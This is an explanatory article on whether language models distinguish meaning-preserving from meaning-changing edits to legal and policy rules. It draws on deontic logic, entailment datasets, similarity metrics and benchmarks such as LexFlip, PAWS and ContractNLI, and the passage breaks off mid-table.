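# Whether language models can tell meaning-preserving edits from meaning-changing edits to rules

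## What it means for an edit to change a rule

A rule is a written statement of what someone must, may or must not do. Statutes, contracts, workplace policies and the instructions that companies give to chatbots consist largely of rules. Some revisions to these texts make the wording clearer or shorter, and anyone who complied before the revision still complies after it. Other revisions change what people have to do, and a single word can be enough. Lawyers and legislative drafters have always had to tell the two apart. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and interpret language, now have to do so too when they compare drafts, simplify legal text for lay readers and carry out written instructions that their users later amend. Measuring how reliably they do this requires some care in defining what counts as a change.

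Consider this clause: "An operator must report an outage to the regulator within 72 hours if it affects more than 500 customers." Its requirement is what it demands, permits or forbids. The requirement amounts to a list of every possible situation with a verdict for each: the operator complied, the operator broke the rule, or the rule did not apply. An edit changes the meaning if it changes the verdict in at least one situation, however improbable, and otherwise preserves it. The facts that produce the different verdict are a distinguishing case. Changes to tone, emphasis or ease of reading matter to readers, but they do not count as changes in meaning because they do not alter what the operator must do.

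### Five edits to the outage clause

Putting the clause into the passive voice changes the word order a good deal but keeps the requirement the same: "An outage must be reported to the regulator by the operator within 72 hours if it affects more than 500 customers." However, drafters who use the passive often drop "by the operator", which changes the rule. If a wholesale supplier reports the outage and the operator does not, the operator has broken the original rule, but under the shortened version somebody has reported the outage and nobody is clearly at fault.

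Replacing "must" with "may" turns a duty into a permission. An operator that tells no one about a week-long outage affecting ten thousand customers breaches a rule that it "must" report such outages, but not a rule that it "may" report them. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) uses the French equivalent, *doit* to *peut*, as the lead example for its test set, which is drawn from Quebec's statutes on car insurance and road safety. The original and edited texts in that set have an average word overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the meaning is reversed with very little change in wording.

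The change from "more than 500" to "500 or more" is harder to notice because both versions give the same result for every outage except one that affects exactly 500 customers. (Changing "more than 500" to "at least 501" would preserve the meaning, since customers come in whole numbers, even though it changes the number in the text.) Drafters use both forms. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* explains the US rules on breaches of health data, which require notice to the media when a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction but set the threshold for notice to the government at 500 or more individuals. A breach affecting exactly 500 residents of one state therefore meets only the government threshold.

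"72 hours" and "three days" can mean different things, depending on how the surrounding law counts time. Suppose the outage begins at 10:20 on a Wednesday, with no public holidays nearby. Under the *Rules of Civil Procedure, Rule 6*, US federal courts start counting a period in hours immediately. If it would end on a weekend, they extend it to the same time on the next working day, which here is 10:20 on Monday. For a period in days, they leave out the day of the event, count Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and then extend the deadline to the end of Monday. An operator that reports at noon on Monday is therefore late under "72 hours" but on time under "three days".

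The gap is wider under European Union law, as set out in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council* (1971). A period in hours excludes the hour of the event and gets no weekend extension, so 72 hours run out at 11:00 on Saturday. A period in days does get the extension, so three days last until the end of Monday. The same edit therefore moves the deadline by sixty-one hours under the European method, compared with less than fourteen under the American one. The edit would change nothing in a contract that defined a day as any 24 consecutive hours and did not treat weekends differently.

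Whether replacing "outage" with "service interruption" changes a rule depends partly on the rest of the document. If a definitions section limits "outage" to a complete loss of service for more than ten minutes and leaves "service interruption" undefined, the edit may extend the rule to slowdowns and thirty-second drops. If the same revision renames the defined term everywhere, including in the definition, the rule's meaning stays the same. If the document defines neither term, competent readers may disagree about whether the meaning has changed, and consulting a dictionary will not resolve the disagreement.

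Definitions elsewhere can also force drafters to change a rule's words to keep its effect. Until 2009, US federal courts skipped weekends and holidays when they counted civil deadlines shorter than 11 days. The amended Rule 6 has them count every day. The drafting committee replaced most 10-day periods with 14-day periods because ten days under the old method had most often come to fourteen. If the committee had left those periods unchanged, most of them would have become about four days shorter. In the appellate rules, "3 calendar days" became "3 days" because, as the note to *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* explains, "calendar" no longer added anything once every day counted. A model given only the two versions of one sentence can get such cases right only by luck, so the correct answer is that the effect depends on text it has not been given.

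### An older distinction, made for prose

Researchers who studied how people revise essays made a similar distinction. In "Analyzing Revision" (1981), Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published a taxonomy of revisions, which Guislain (1988) reproduces in *Revision*. It mainly separates text-base changes, which add information to a text or remove it, from surface changes, which do neither. Surface changes include formal corrections, such as spelling and punctuation, and "meaning-preserving" changes, which paraphrase. Faigley and Witte classified text-base changes as macrostructure changes if they would alter a summary of the text, and as microstructure changes otherwise.

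They used the scheme to compare six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. When the experts revised those students' essays, they made more changes that altered the gist.

The scheme fits essays better than rules. Faigley and Witte listed "tense, number, modality" among the formal corrections, next to spelling, and modality is the grammatical category of "must" and "may". The edit that abolishes the operator's duty therefore counts as a formal correction under the list, even though it fits the general definition of a text-base change. The summary test has a related weakness. "Operators report big outages within three days" remains a fair summary of the clause after either the edit to the 500-customer threshold or the edit to the deadline. Someone revising an essay can reasonably treat such details as minor,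 but they matter to an operator with exactly 500 customers offline.

The division has nevertheless lasted. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) surveyed later taxonomies in *Making Revisions Understandable* and found the same split near the top of many of them, including schemes for academic writing and for Wikipedia. Work on regulation uses finer labels. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on US rulemaking, has 14 types of change between a proposed obligation and its final form, including a tighter or looser threshold, a shorter or longer timeline and "cosmetic only". The change to "500 or more" would count as a tighter threshold under this scheme, whether or not it changed a summary. *DOCKET* also classifies clarified definitions as changes that add no burden, which is doubtful for a term like "outage", because clarifying it can change who has to report.

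### Two errors and how to count them

Anyone who sorts edits into "changed" and "unchanged" can make two kinds of error. A missed change is a meaning-changing edit sorted as "unchanged", which leaves the operator following the old rule. The other error is a false alarm, where a meaning-preserving edit is sorted as "changed". This wastes a lawyer's time, and if it happens often enough, people learn to ignore the warnings.

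The two errors trade off because both depend on how much evidence a model requires before it flags an edit. If it flags every edit that looks at all doubtful, it will miss few changes but raise many false alarms. If it waits for strong evidence, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more changes. A model can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling which edits matter. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from the detection of safety violations in chatbot responses. Among 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations, one automated judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while another missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, although it missed nearly twice as many violations.

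An invented test shows how the usual measures behave. Of 100 edits, 20 change the requirement and 80 preserve it:

| | Model answers "changed" | Model answers "unchanged" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changes the requirement | 15 | 5 (missed changes) |
| Edit preserves the requirement | 10 (false alarms) | 70 |

Precision is the share of the model's "changed" answers that are right, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real changes that the model labels "changed", here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for "unchanged" (0.90), which gives 0.78. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 0.85.

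Now compare that model with two that never read the edit:

| | Accuracy | F1 for "changed" | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Always "unchanged" | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Always "changed" | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Always answering "unchanged" comes within five points of the accuracy of actually judging each edit. F1 penalizes that strategy but can reward always answering "changed". If the proportions were reversed, with 80 edits changing the requirement and 20 preserving it, always answering "changed" would earn an F1 of 0.89. Collot and colleagues trace the weakness to the formula, which ignores correct "unchanged" answers. If the 70 in the table were 7,000, the F1 for "changed" would still be 0.67. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for "changed" and the recall for "unchanged", because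 a constant answer scores 0.50 whatever the mix of edits.

Lopsided tests are common enough for this to matter. All 373 edits in Baral's set change the legal force of the sentence. The set also includes comparisons between identical sentences, but a program that answered "changed" whenever two texts differed at all would pass perfectly. Baral acknowledges that the test lacks a control group of harmless paraphrases. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) trained a classifier on ordinary revisions, using 4,018 edits that crowdworkers had labelled by intention, and the classifier made both kinds of error. On edits that changed the meaning, it had a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.53, so more than half of its alarms were false and it missed about three changes in ten. The classifier is old by the field's standards, and its figures are useful mainly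 for showing that a single F1 can hide two different problems.

### Judging an edit and applying a rule

All these scores measure judging, in which the model sees both versions and says whether the requirement changed. Applying a rule is a separate ability, in which the model receives one version, old or new, and must act on it or decide a case under it, perhaps without knowing that another version exists. The evidence often mixes the two, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model might decide the 500-customer case correctly under either wording of the threshold, yet call the wordings equivalent when comparing them because it never considered that case. Finding a case that the two wordings decide differently is a separate task, and formal search methods can do part of it. A model might also notice the edit immediately but, halfway through a long job, follow the more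 familiar rule instead.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the second kind of failure. AI agents were given computer tasks and simulated robot tasks. Each task had three versions of a rule that called for different behaviour from the same starting point, such as rewriting one notification in different letter cases. Before acting, the agent answered a multiple-choice question about its rule. On computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. On robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the matching runs.

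Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of execution, since an agent can know where a block belongs and still fail to place it with a robot arm, and in these runs the agents also had to infer the rule from a video. The questions covered one version at a time, so the agent never had to compare two. The results across versions bear more directly on edited rules. GPT-6 Astra completed between 49% and 76% of the computer tasks under any single version, but only 37.8% under all three. An agent that follows its habits can satisfy at most one version of each task, so it can pass a test with a single version without following the rule.

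*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, without robots or video. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much older model, had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt gave the procedure: assume that they are, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. Stating the rule improved accuracy on short and moderate-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. Stronger models may well manage far longer sequences, but a model can still have a correct rule in its prompt and fail to apply it consistently.

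Researchers use three kinds of tool to judge edits, and Baral tried all three on the same set of edits. A similarity score measures how alike two texts are, using either the words they share or the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model assigns to them. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or classify texts. An entailment model is trained on labelled examples to predict whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference (NLI).

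## Sameness as mutual entailment

An entailment model tests in one direction, such as whether the new version of a rule follows from the old one. Sameness can be defined as entailment in both directions, so two versions of a rule mean the same if and only if each follows from the other. For duties, the new version follows from the old one if everyone who complies with the old version also complies with the new one.

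Suppose an amendment changes "An operator must report any outage" to "An operator must report any major outage". The new duty follows from the old, because an operator that reports every outage also reports the major ones. The old duty doesn't follow from the new, because an operator could report the major outages and ignore the minor ones. The amendment has therefore weakened the duty. The failed entailment also helps identify a case that distinguishes the rules. Here, leaving a minor outage unreported breaches only the old rule. If the old duty follows from the new but not the reverse, the duty has become stricter. Sometimes neither duty follows from the other. Changing "any outage within 72 hours" to "any major outage within 24 hours" frees the operator from reporting minor outages but gives it less time to report major ones.

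The same added word can have the opposite effect elsewhere in a rule:

| Where "major" is added | Before | After | What follows from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | must report any outage | must report any major outage | New follows from old |
| Exception | must publish a weekly summary, except in a week with an outage | must publish a weekly summary, except in a week with a major outage | Old follows from new |
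| Permission | may postpone maintenance during any outage | may postpone maintenance during any major outage | New follows from old |

Adding "major" to the exception strengthens the duty. After a week with one minor outage, the operator owes a summary under the new text but not under the old. The new permission follows from the old because it grants part of what the old one granted, but it leaves the operator less freedom. If another rule sets a maintenance schedule, the operator must now keep to it during minor outages. If entailment fails in either direction, the meaning has changed, but working out who gains also requires knowing whether the edit touched a duty, an exception or a permission.

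### How one rule can follow from another

Entailment is usually a relation between statements that can be true or false, and an order is neither, a problem philosophers call Jörgensen's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes a common way around it, which is to separate issuing a rule from reporting one. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" can create a permission, while a passerby who uses the same words reports that the permission already exists, which can be true or false. Comparing two versions of a rule requires only such reports.

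Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission. In its best-known system, standard deontic logic, OA means "A is obligatory" and PA means "A is permitted". A situation is acceptable if everyone in it meets their obligations. OA is true if A happens in every acceptable situation, and PA is true if A happens in at least one. There is always at least one acceptable situation, so "must" entails "may". But "may" does not entail "must", so changing "must" to "may" weakens a rule.

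The system also has a principle called inheritance: if A cannot happen without B, then OA entails OB. This is because if A happens in every acceptable situation, and B happens whenever A does, then B happens in every acceptable situation too. Inheritance justifies the step from an obligation to report every outage to an obligation to report every major outage, but it also justifies some much stranger steps.

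### Ross's paradox

Alf Ross pointed out one of them in 1941. Mailing a letter entails mailing it or burning it. By inheritance, a duty to mail the letter then entails a duty to mail it or burn it, which a person could apparently fulfil by burning the letter.

Some philosophers reject inheritance for this reason, while others defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen blamed the paradox on an elementary confusion. Castañeda attributed the oddity to how people talk, because nobody who knows that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it.

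The paradox barely affects the two-way test. In Ross's example, the duty to mail the letter remains in force, so burning it is still a breach. Amending the rule from "must mail" to "must mail or burn" removes that duty, so burning the letter then complies. Under inheritance, the amendment correctly counts as weakening the duty. Someone who rejects inheritance might conclude that neither version follows from the other, but would still count the edit as a change, because "must mail" does not follow from "must mail or burn" on either view.

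### Free-choice permission

Permissions with "or" are harder to handle. Most people who are told "You may take an apple or a pear" conclude that they may take an apple. This does not follow in standard deontic logic, where the permission is true if at least one acceptable situation includes taking an apple or a pear. That situation could include taking only a pear. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) traces this puzzle, called free-choice permission, to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1968 and Hans Kamp in 1973.

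If a drafter changes "A customer may cancel by phone or by email" to "A customer may cancel by phone and may also cancel by email", ordinary readers see the same two options in both versions. Under standard deontic logic, the old version does not entail the new one, so the two-way test wrongly reports a change in meaning. If the drafter instead starts with "may cancel by phone" and adds "or by email", the test detects a change but gets its direction wrong. The shorter permission entails the longer one, but not the reverse, so the edit seems to make the permission vaguer, when in practice it gives the customer a second way to cancel.

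A test of mutual entailment can also miss a change in meaning. "The operator may disconnect a customer who has not paid" and "The operator may disconnect a customer who has not paid, with or without notice" are equivalent in standard deontic logic, because every disconnection happens either with notice or without it. But the longer version appears to allow disconnection without notice, while the shorter one leaves that question to other rules. If another clause requires a week's notice, the added words may override it or conflict with it.

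Adding the ordinary inference to the logic as a new principle does not solve the problem. If "may do A or B" always entailed "may do A", then any permission to disconnect a customer would entail permission to do so without notice, since disconnecting is the same as disconnecting with or without notice. The same reasoning would also yield permission to disconnect the customer and smash the router. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that logicians must restrict the principle or abandon it. In its restricted version, "may do A or B" entails "may do A" only if nothing else forbids A. This blocks the inference to smashing the router, but it also makes the meaning of "with or without notice" depend on the other rules in force.

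A more radical response is to stop treating logically equivalent phrases as interchangeable after "must" and "may". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses work in this direction by Kit Fine, who interprets a command in terms of the actions that exactly comply with or exactly contravene it.

The definition therefore fails for free choice if "follows" means "follows in standard deontic logic". It works if "follows" means what a competent reader would infer, but then logic alone is not enough to determine whether two versions match.

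### Definitions and cross-references

A rule about an "outage" and one about a "service interruption" may entail each other only when read with definitions given elsewhere. Cross-references also make a rule's meaning depend on other text. Suppose a clause requires operators to report "any outage listed in section 4", and an amendment inserts a new section earlier in the document, so that section 4 becomes section 5. The drafter must then change the number in the clause to preserve its meaning, because the original wording would now refer to a different section.

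The remedy is to compare each version together with the text it depends on. The old and new rules, each combined with its own definitions, should entail each other. This can mean reading a lot of text, but it doesn't change the definition of sameness. The comparison fails only where the document doesn't settle the meaning, as when an important term is never defined.

### Entailment as a labelled task

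Natural language inference (NLI) replaced formal proof with human judgement. Annotators judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. This approach suits inferences like free choice, which people draw although standard logic does not license them, but a model learns only from the kinds of sentence in its training data. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that researchers found few negations in existing datasets and could often delete one without changing the correct label. A model could therefore score well on such data while making little use of "not", which is a serious weakness in a tool for comparing rules.

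Testing both directions also affects false alarms and missed changes differently. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each direction, with independent errors. It gets both directions right for 81% of meaning-preserving edits and raises false alarms on the other 19%. It misses a weakened duty only if it correctly accepts the direction that holds and wrongly accepts the one that fails, which happens 9% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a two-way test will still tend to produce false alarms because the model must find entailment in both directions to classify an edit as meaning-preserving.

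### From ContractNLI to two-way comparison

Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning applied NLI to contracts in 2021 with ContractNLI, a dataset of 607 non-disclosure agreements, each paired with the same 17 hypotheses. Annotators labelled each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned, and marked the passages that justified the first two labels. One hypothesis is that the recipient must destroy or return some confidential information when the agreement ends. An agreement that requires the recipient to return everything entails this hypothesis only if a duty to return entails a duty to destroy or return, which is the inference in Ross's paradox.

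The dataset tests entailment in only one direction, from a whole agreement to a short sentence. Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi (2024), in *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison*, used it to test language models before building a two-way system at JPMorgan Chase. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.91 on entailments and 0.70 on contradictions. Mixtral, an open model they trained further on the task, reached 0.93 and 0.74. Koreeda and Manning's original model scored about 0.84 on entailments but below 0.40 on contradictions.

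The comparison favours the newer models, because Narendra and colleagues told them to answer only "Entailment" or "Contradiction", while the original model also had to recognise hypotheses that the agreement did not mention. That third label matters a lot for edits, since deleting a duty from a contract usually leaves the duty unmentioned without contradicting it.

The JPMorgan system compares negotiated contracts with the bank's own template. Its developers had 25 supplier contracts, five of them with later amendments. They converted scanned pages to text and used GPT-4 to write the amendments into the original contracts. GPT-4 then split each template clause into short statements, which the developers call concepts. For each concept, the system retrieved the relevant passages of the contract, added any sections they cited, and asked GPT-4 whether the contract covered the concept. It also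 checked the reverse direction by asking what the contract clause contained that the template's concepts did not. The developers collected the differences in a library, sorted by frequency, so that lawyers could see which terms suppliers often renegotiated.

Narendra and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly classified 96.46% of the concepts as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The annotators who checked its answers had experience with legal documents but were not trained lawyers. The researchers do not break this figure down by label, so if most concepts appeared unchanged in most contracts, a system that always answered "entailed" could also have scored well. They also give no separate score for the reverse direction, which would find duties added to a contract.

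Splitting clauses can also change their meaning. In an example from the paper, a template clause requires a supplier to have procedures for detecting identity theft whenever its work involves certain unencrypted consumer data. GPT-4 split the clause into two concepts, that the work may include such data and that the supplier must have the procedures. The second concept omits the condition, which makes it stricter than the clause, so a contract that copied the template word for word would not, strictly speaking, entail it. For the question about coverage, the developers also count a concept as covered whether the contract entails or contradicts it. A contract that reversed a duty would therefore count as covering it, and a lawyer would have to notice the reversal in GPT-4's explanation.

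### Recent models on contracts, negation and modal verbs

Newer models can still change their answer when nothing relevant in a contract has changed. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on 200 ContractNLI cases. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the contracts over several rounds and kept rewrites that made Qwen less accurate, provided an automated check found the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 15.6% on average. In one case, the rewrite added formal recitals ("WHEREAS...") and notice addresses to an agreement that did not mention returning or destroying information. The largest Qwen model labelled the case correctly in all ten attempts before the rewrite and in three afterwards.

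These results come from a deliberate search for weak points, so they do not show how often ordinary edits cause errors. When Kumaran and colleagues made a single round of rewrites under the same checks, average accuracy changed by at most 0.3%. They also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. Nobody verified by hand that the contract rewrites preserved the correct answers, so some of the larger drop may come from edits that did change the answer.

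Researchers can also use contracts and statutes to test specific kinds of wording. *LOGicalThought* (2025) includes negated and if-then hypotheses built from ContractNLI and from SARA, a set of problems about US tax law. One hypothesis is that a particular subsection does not apply to someone's job.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested modal verbs in isolation, using short sentences and models that are now old. GPT-4o never inferred "must" from "may", so a two-way test with GPT-4o would have caught every edit from "must" to "may" in the paper's set. It did worse on a harmless rewording, accepting inferences like that from "You are not permitted to do this" to "You must not do this" only 72% of the time. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, acceptance fell to 32%, and to zero for rules that contradicted common sense. With worked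 examples in the prompt, acceptance rose to 90%. Two smaller models, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, made a more dangerous mistake. About a third of the time, they inferred "must not" from "allowed not to", which turns a free choice into a prohibition.

GPT-4o also accepted only 57% of inferences from "must" to "may", although it accepted every inference in the logically equivalent form, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Part of this inconsistency comes from the test. In one item, "You can choose to take care of your health" is supposed to follow from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this inference for the reasonable reason that a duty leaves no choice.

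The same study tested rules with "all" and "if". A rule that all first-year students must submit assignments does not imply that other students are exempt, since another rule may cover them. GPT-4o was less reliable on problems of this kind, where both the second premise and the conclusion contained a negation, than on problems without negation. Anyone who wrongly infers that other students are exempt will think that editing "First-year students must submit assignments" to "Only first-year students must submit assignments" preserves its meaning.

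In a later study, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, the same group (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 20 problems on free choice and 20 on Ross's paradox. Four were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers labelled the everyday answers themselves, using the logic and linguistics literature, and did not survey ordinary readers.

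| Share of answers that match the everyday reading | Reasoning models | Other models, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| "May do A or B" entails "may do A" (yes) | 36% | 80% |
| "Must do A" entails "must do A or B" (no) | 13% | 50% |

The reasoning models' answers usually matched standard logic. The first row matters more for comparing edits, because a model that rejects free choice will wrongly report a change in meaning when a drafter splits "may cancel by phone or by email" into two permissions. A model that accepts Ross's inference can still recognise that adding "or burn it" changes the duty.

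Instructions helped only partly. On problems where logic and everyday reading disagree, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the everyday answer 9% of the time by default. When Ozeki and colleagues told it to answer as people naturally would, the share rose to 49%. When they asked for strict formal logic, it gave the logical answer 97% of the time. These are not the strongest models available in late 2026, but the result shows a practical problem with using an LLM to judge two-way entailment. If the prompt asks only whether one rule "follows from" another, the model has to choose between the logical and everyday standards, which give different answers for permissions as common as "by phone or by email".

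## Similar wording mistaken for the same meaning

Similarity scores measure only how alike two texts are, so using them doesn't require choosing between formal logic and everyday reading. They take little enough compute to run on every clause of a long document. They are good at finding passages about the same subject but poor at detecting minimal edits.

### Shared words

Token Jaccard, one of the simplest similarity scores, divides the number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) that two texts share by the number of distinct tokens in the two texts combined. This version of the outage clause has 20 distinct words: "An operator must report any outage to the regulator within 72 hours if it affects more than 500 residential customers."

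Changing "must" to "may" leaves 19 shared words. Together the two versions contain 21 words, so the score is 19/21, or about 0.90. Other edits to the same clause score as follows:

| Edit | Shared words | Words in either version | Token Jaccard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "must" to "may" | 19 | 21 | 0.90 | Changed |
| "72" to "seventy-two" | 19 | 21 | 0.90 | Same |
| "Any outage must be reported to the regulator by the operator..." | 18 | 23 | 0.78 | Same |

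No cut-off score separates these edits correctly. A program that accepts the passive version at 0.78 as harmless must also accept the edit that abolishes the duty. The problem gets worse in longer texts, because replacing one word in a clause of n distinct words gives a score of (n − 1)/(n + 1). In a clause of 100 distinct words, changing "must" to "may" gives a score of 0.98.

### Averaged vectors

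Most similarity scores now compare vectors that an embedding model produces to represent texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A text's vector is often the average of its token vectors, so each word in a 20-word clause contributes a twentieth. If all the word vectors had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, replacing one word would leave a cosine similarity of 19/20, or 0.95. Replacing "must" with "may" would probably leave a higher similarity, since words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

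Modern models also adjust each token's vector to the surrounding words, so replacing "must" shifts the vectors for "operator" and "report" as well. In principle, these shifts could separate the two versions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes the meaning. For example, one original describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, the paraphrase rewords the description, and the distractor changes "open" to "closed". A model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

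Two recent embedding models, from the Qwen3 and KaLM families, succeeded almost every time when the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as "open", or a relation, such as "inside". Edits to rules usually resemble these harder cases. The amended clause is still about operators and outages, and only the modal verb, the number or the person who owes the duty has changed.

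Averaging also discards much of the information about word order. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared averaged token vectors with vectors kept in sequence, using the large open model DeepSeek-V3. Averaging made paraphrases look more alike, because they often put the same content in a different order, and made sentences with the same grammatical structure look less alike. Making paraphrases look more alike is useful for a search engine, but word order also shows who must do what for whom, as in "The operator must notify the regulator".

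BERTScore, a common check on summaries and simplifications, matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities, rather than using a single vector for each text. After a minimal edit, nearly every token still has an almost perfect match. Rizwan and colleagues used BERTScore to compare genuine summaries of news articles with decoys that an LLM wrote to share wording without summarising the article. The decoy scored at least as high as the genuine summary in 64% of cases.

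### PAWS and how current models score on it

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) was an early large test of this weakness. Its lead example is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words (a token Jaccard of 1). The dataset has 108,463 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and the question site Quora. A program swapped words or names within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as natural. Since most swaps changed the meaning, Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases by machine-translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four of them agreed.

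After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT, a leading model at the time, was right on 90.5% of such pairs but only 33.5% of the Quora pairs in PAWS. Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than a program that always answers "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%. The same addition raised the accuracy of a much simpler model, which represented sentences by their words and pairs of adjacent words, only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

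Chatbots without special training did not immediately solve the problem. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, tested a small Llama 3 model on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. Its error rate was 44.7% when the prompt asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases" and 38.1% when it asked whether they were "expressing the same content". Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 44%. An older type of model trained on PAWS had an error rate of 15.2%, but on another set of sentence pairs, all with different meanings, it labelled 46.6% as paraphrases, compared with between 2.4% and 12.9% for Llama. Training on PAWS had taught the older model to handle the kinds of edit in that test more than to recognise paraphrases in general. Small open models still did poorly a year later. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025)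 reports a best average accuracy of 68.3% on Spanish, Catalan and Galician versions of PAWS.

The most recent results are in *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026). Deng selected pairs from PAWS-X so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same average word overlap, so counting shared words doesn't help tell them apart. *Computation Over Geometry* reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

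| Method | AUC on English pairs |
|---|---|
| Typical embedding models | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Best embedding model of 19 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, answering yes or no | About 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answering yes or no | 0.92 to 0.99 |

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do at least as well. Some of that success may come from memorization, since PAWS has been public since 2019 and could be in the training data. But it could be in the embedding models' training data too, and most of them still score not far above chance.

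### Two checks for legal meaning

Legal texts need a stricter standard than PAWS, whose raters judged ordinary meaning. "Automobile" and "vehicle" are near-synonyms in conversation, but Quebec law limits "automobile" to machines moved by mechanical force, while "vehicle" also includes those moved by human force, such as bicycles. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce FrJUDGE, a set of 297 passages from French-language insurance forms. GPT-4 Turbo simplified each passage, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well the simplification preserved the legal meaning.

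The students used a rubric to put the simplification in one of three brackets: accurate (7 to 10), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). They then took one point off the bracket's top score for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or statement that contradicted the source. An accurate simplification with one error therefore gets 9.

Beauchemin and colleagues trained a small French language model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the students' average rating. On passages held back from training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect. As sanity checks, they also proposed that a metric should give at least 99% to a sentence paired with itself and at most 1% to two unrelated sentences.

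JUDGEBERT failed both checks until its developers added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to the training data and retrained it. Its correlation then rose to 0.97, but the test for the retrained version also included identical and unrelated pairs, which are easy to tell apart. BERTScore reached 0.94 on the same test.

### LexFlip

Baral objects that testing a metric on identical and unrelated sentences cannot show whether it measures meaning. Identical sentences share all their words and unrelated sentences share few, so a program that only counts shared words can tell the two cases apart. Baral built LexFlip as a more informative test, which changes a law's meaning while keeping its wording almost the same.

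Of its 373 edits, 310 belong to six families whose legal effect Baral considers unambiguous:

- modality: "must" becomes "may", or the reverse
- party: "the insured" becomes "the insurer", or the reverse
- polarity: a negation disappears
- quantity: an amount becomes ten times larger
- scope: "all the" becomes "some"
- time: "before" becomes "after", or the reverse

The other 63 are mostly swaps of "and" and "or". A filter removed edits that produced bad French, so that a metric could not detect the altered sentence from its grammar.

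Baral gave each method three comparisons for every statutory sentence: the sentence with itself, with its edited version and with an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. The margin is the share of the method's range that the edit uses up:

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

One version of BERTScore, built on the French model CamemBERT, gave average scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.193, the last two for edited and unrelated sentences. Its margin is 0.018/0.807, or 0.022. The margin would be 1 if a method scored edited sentences the same as unrelated ones.

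| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
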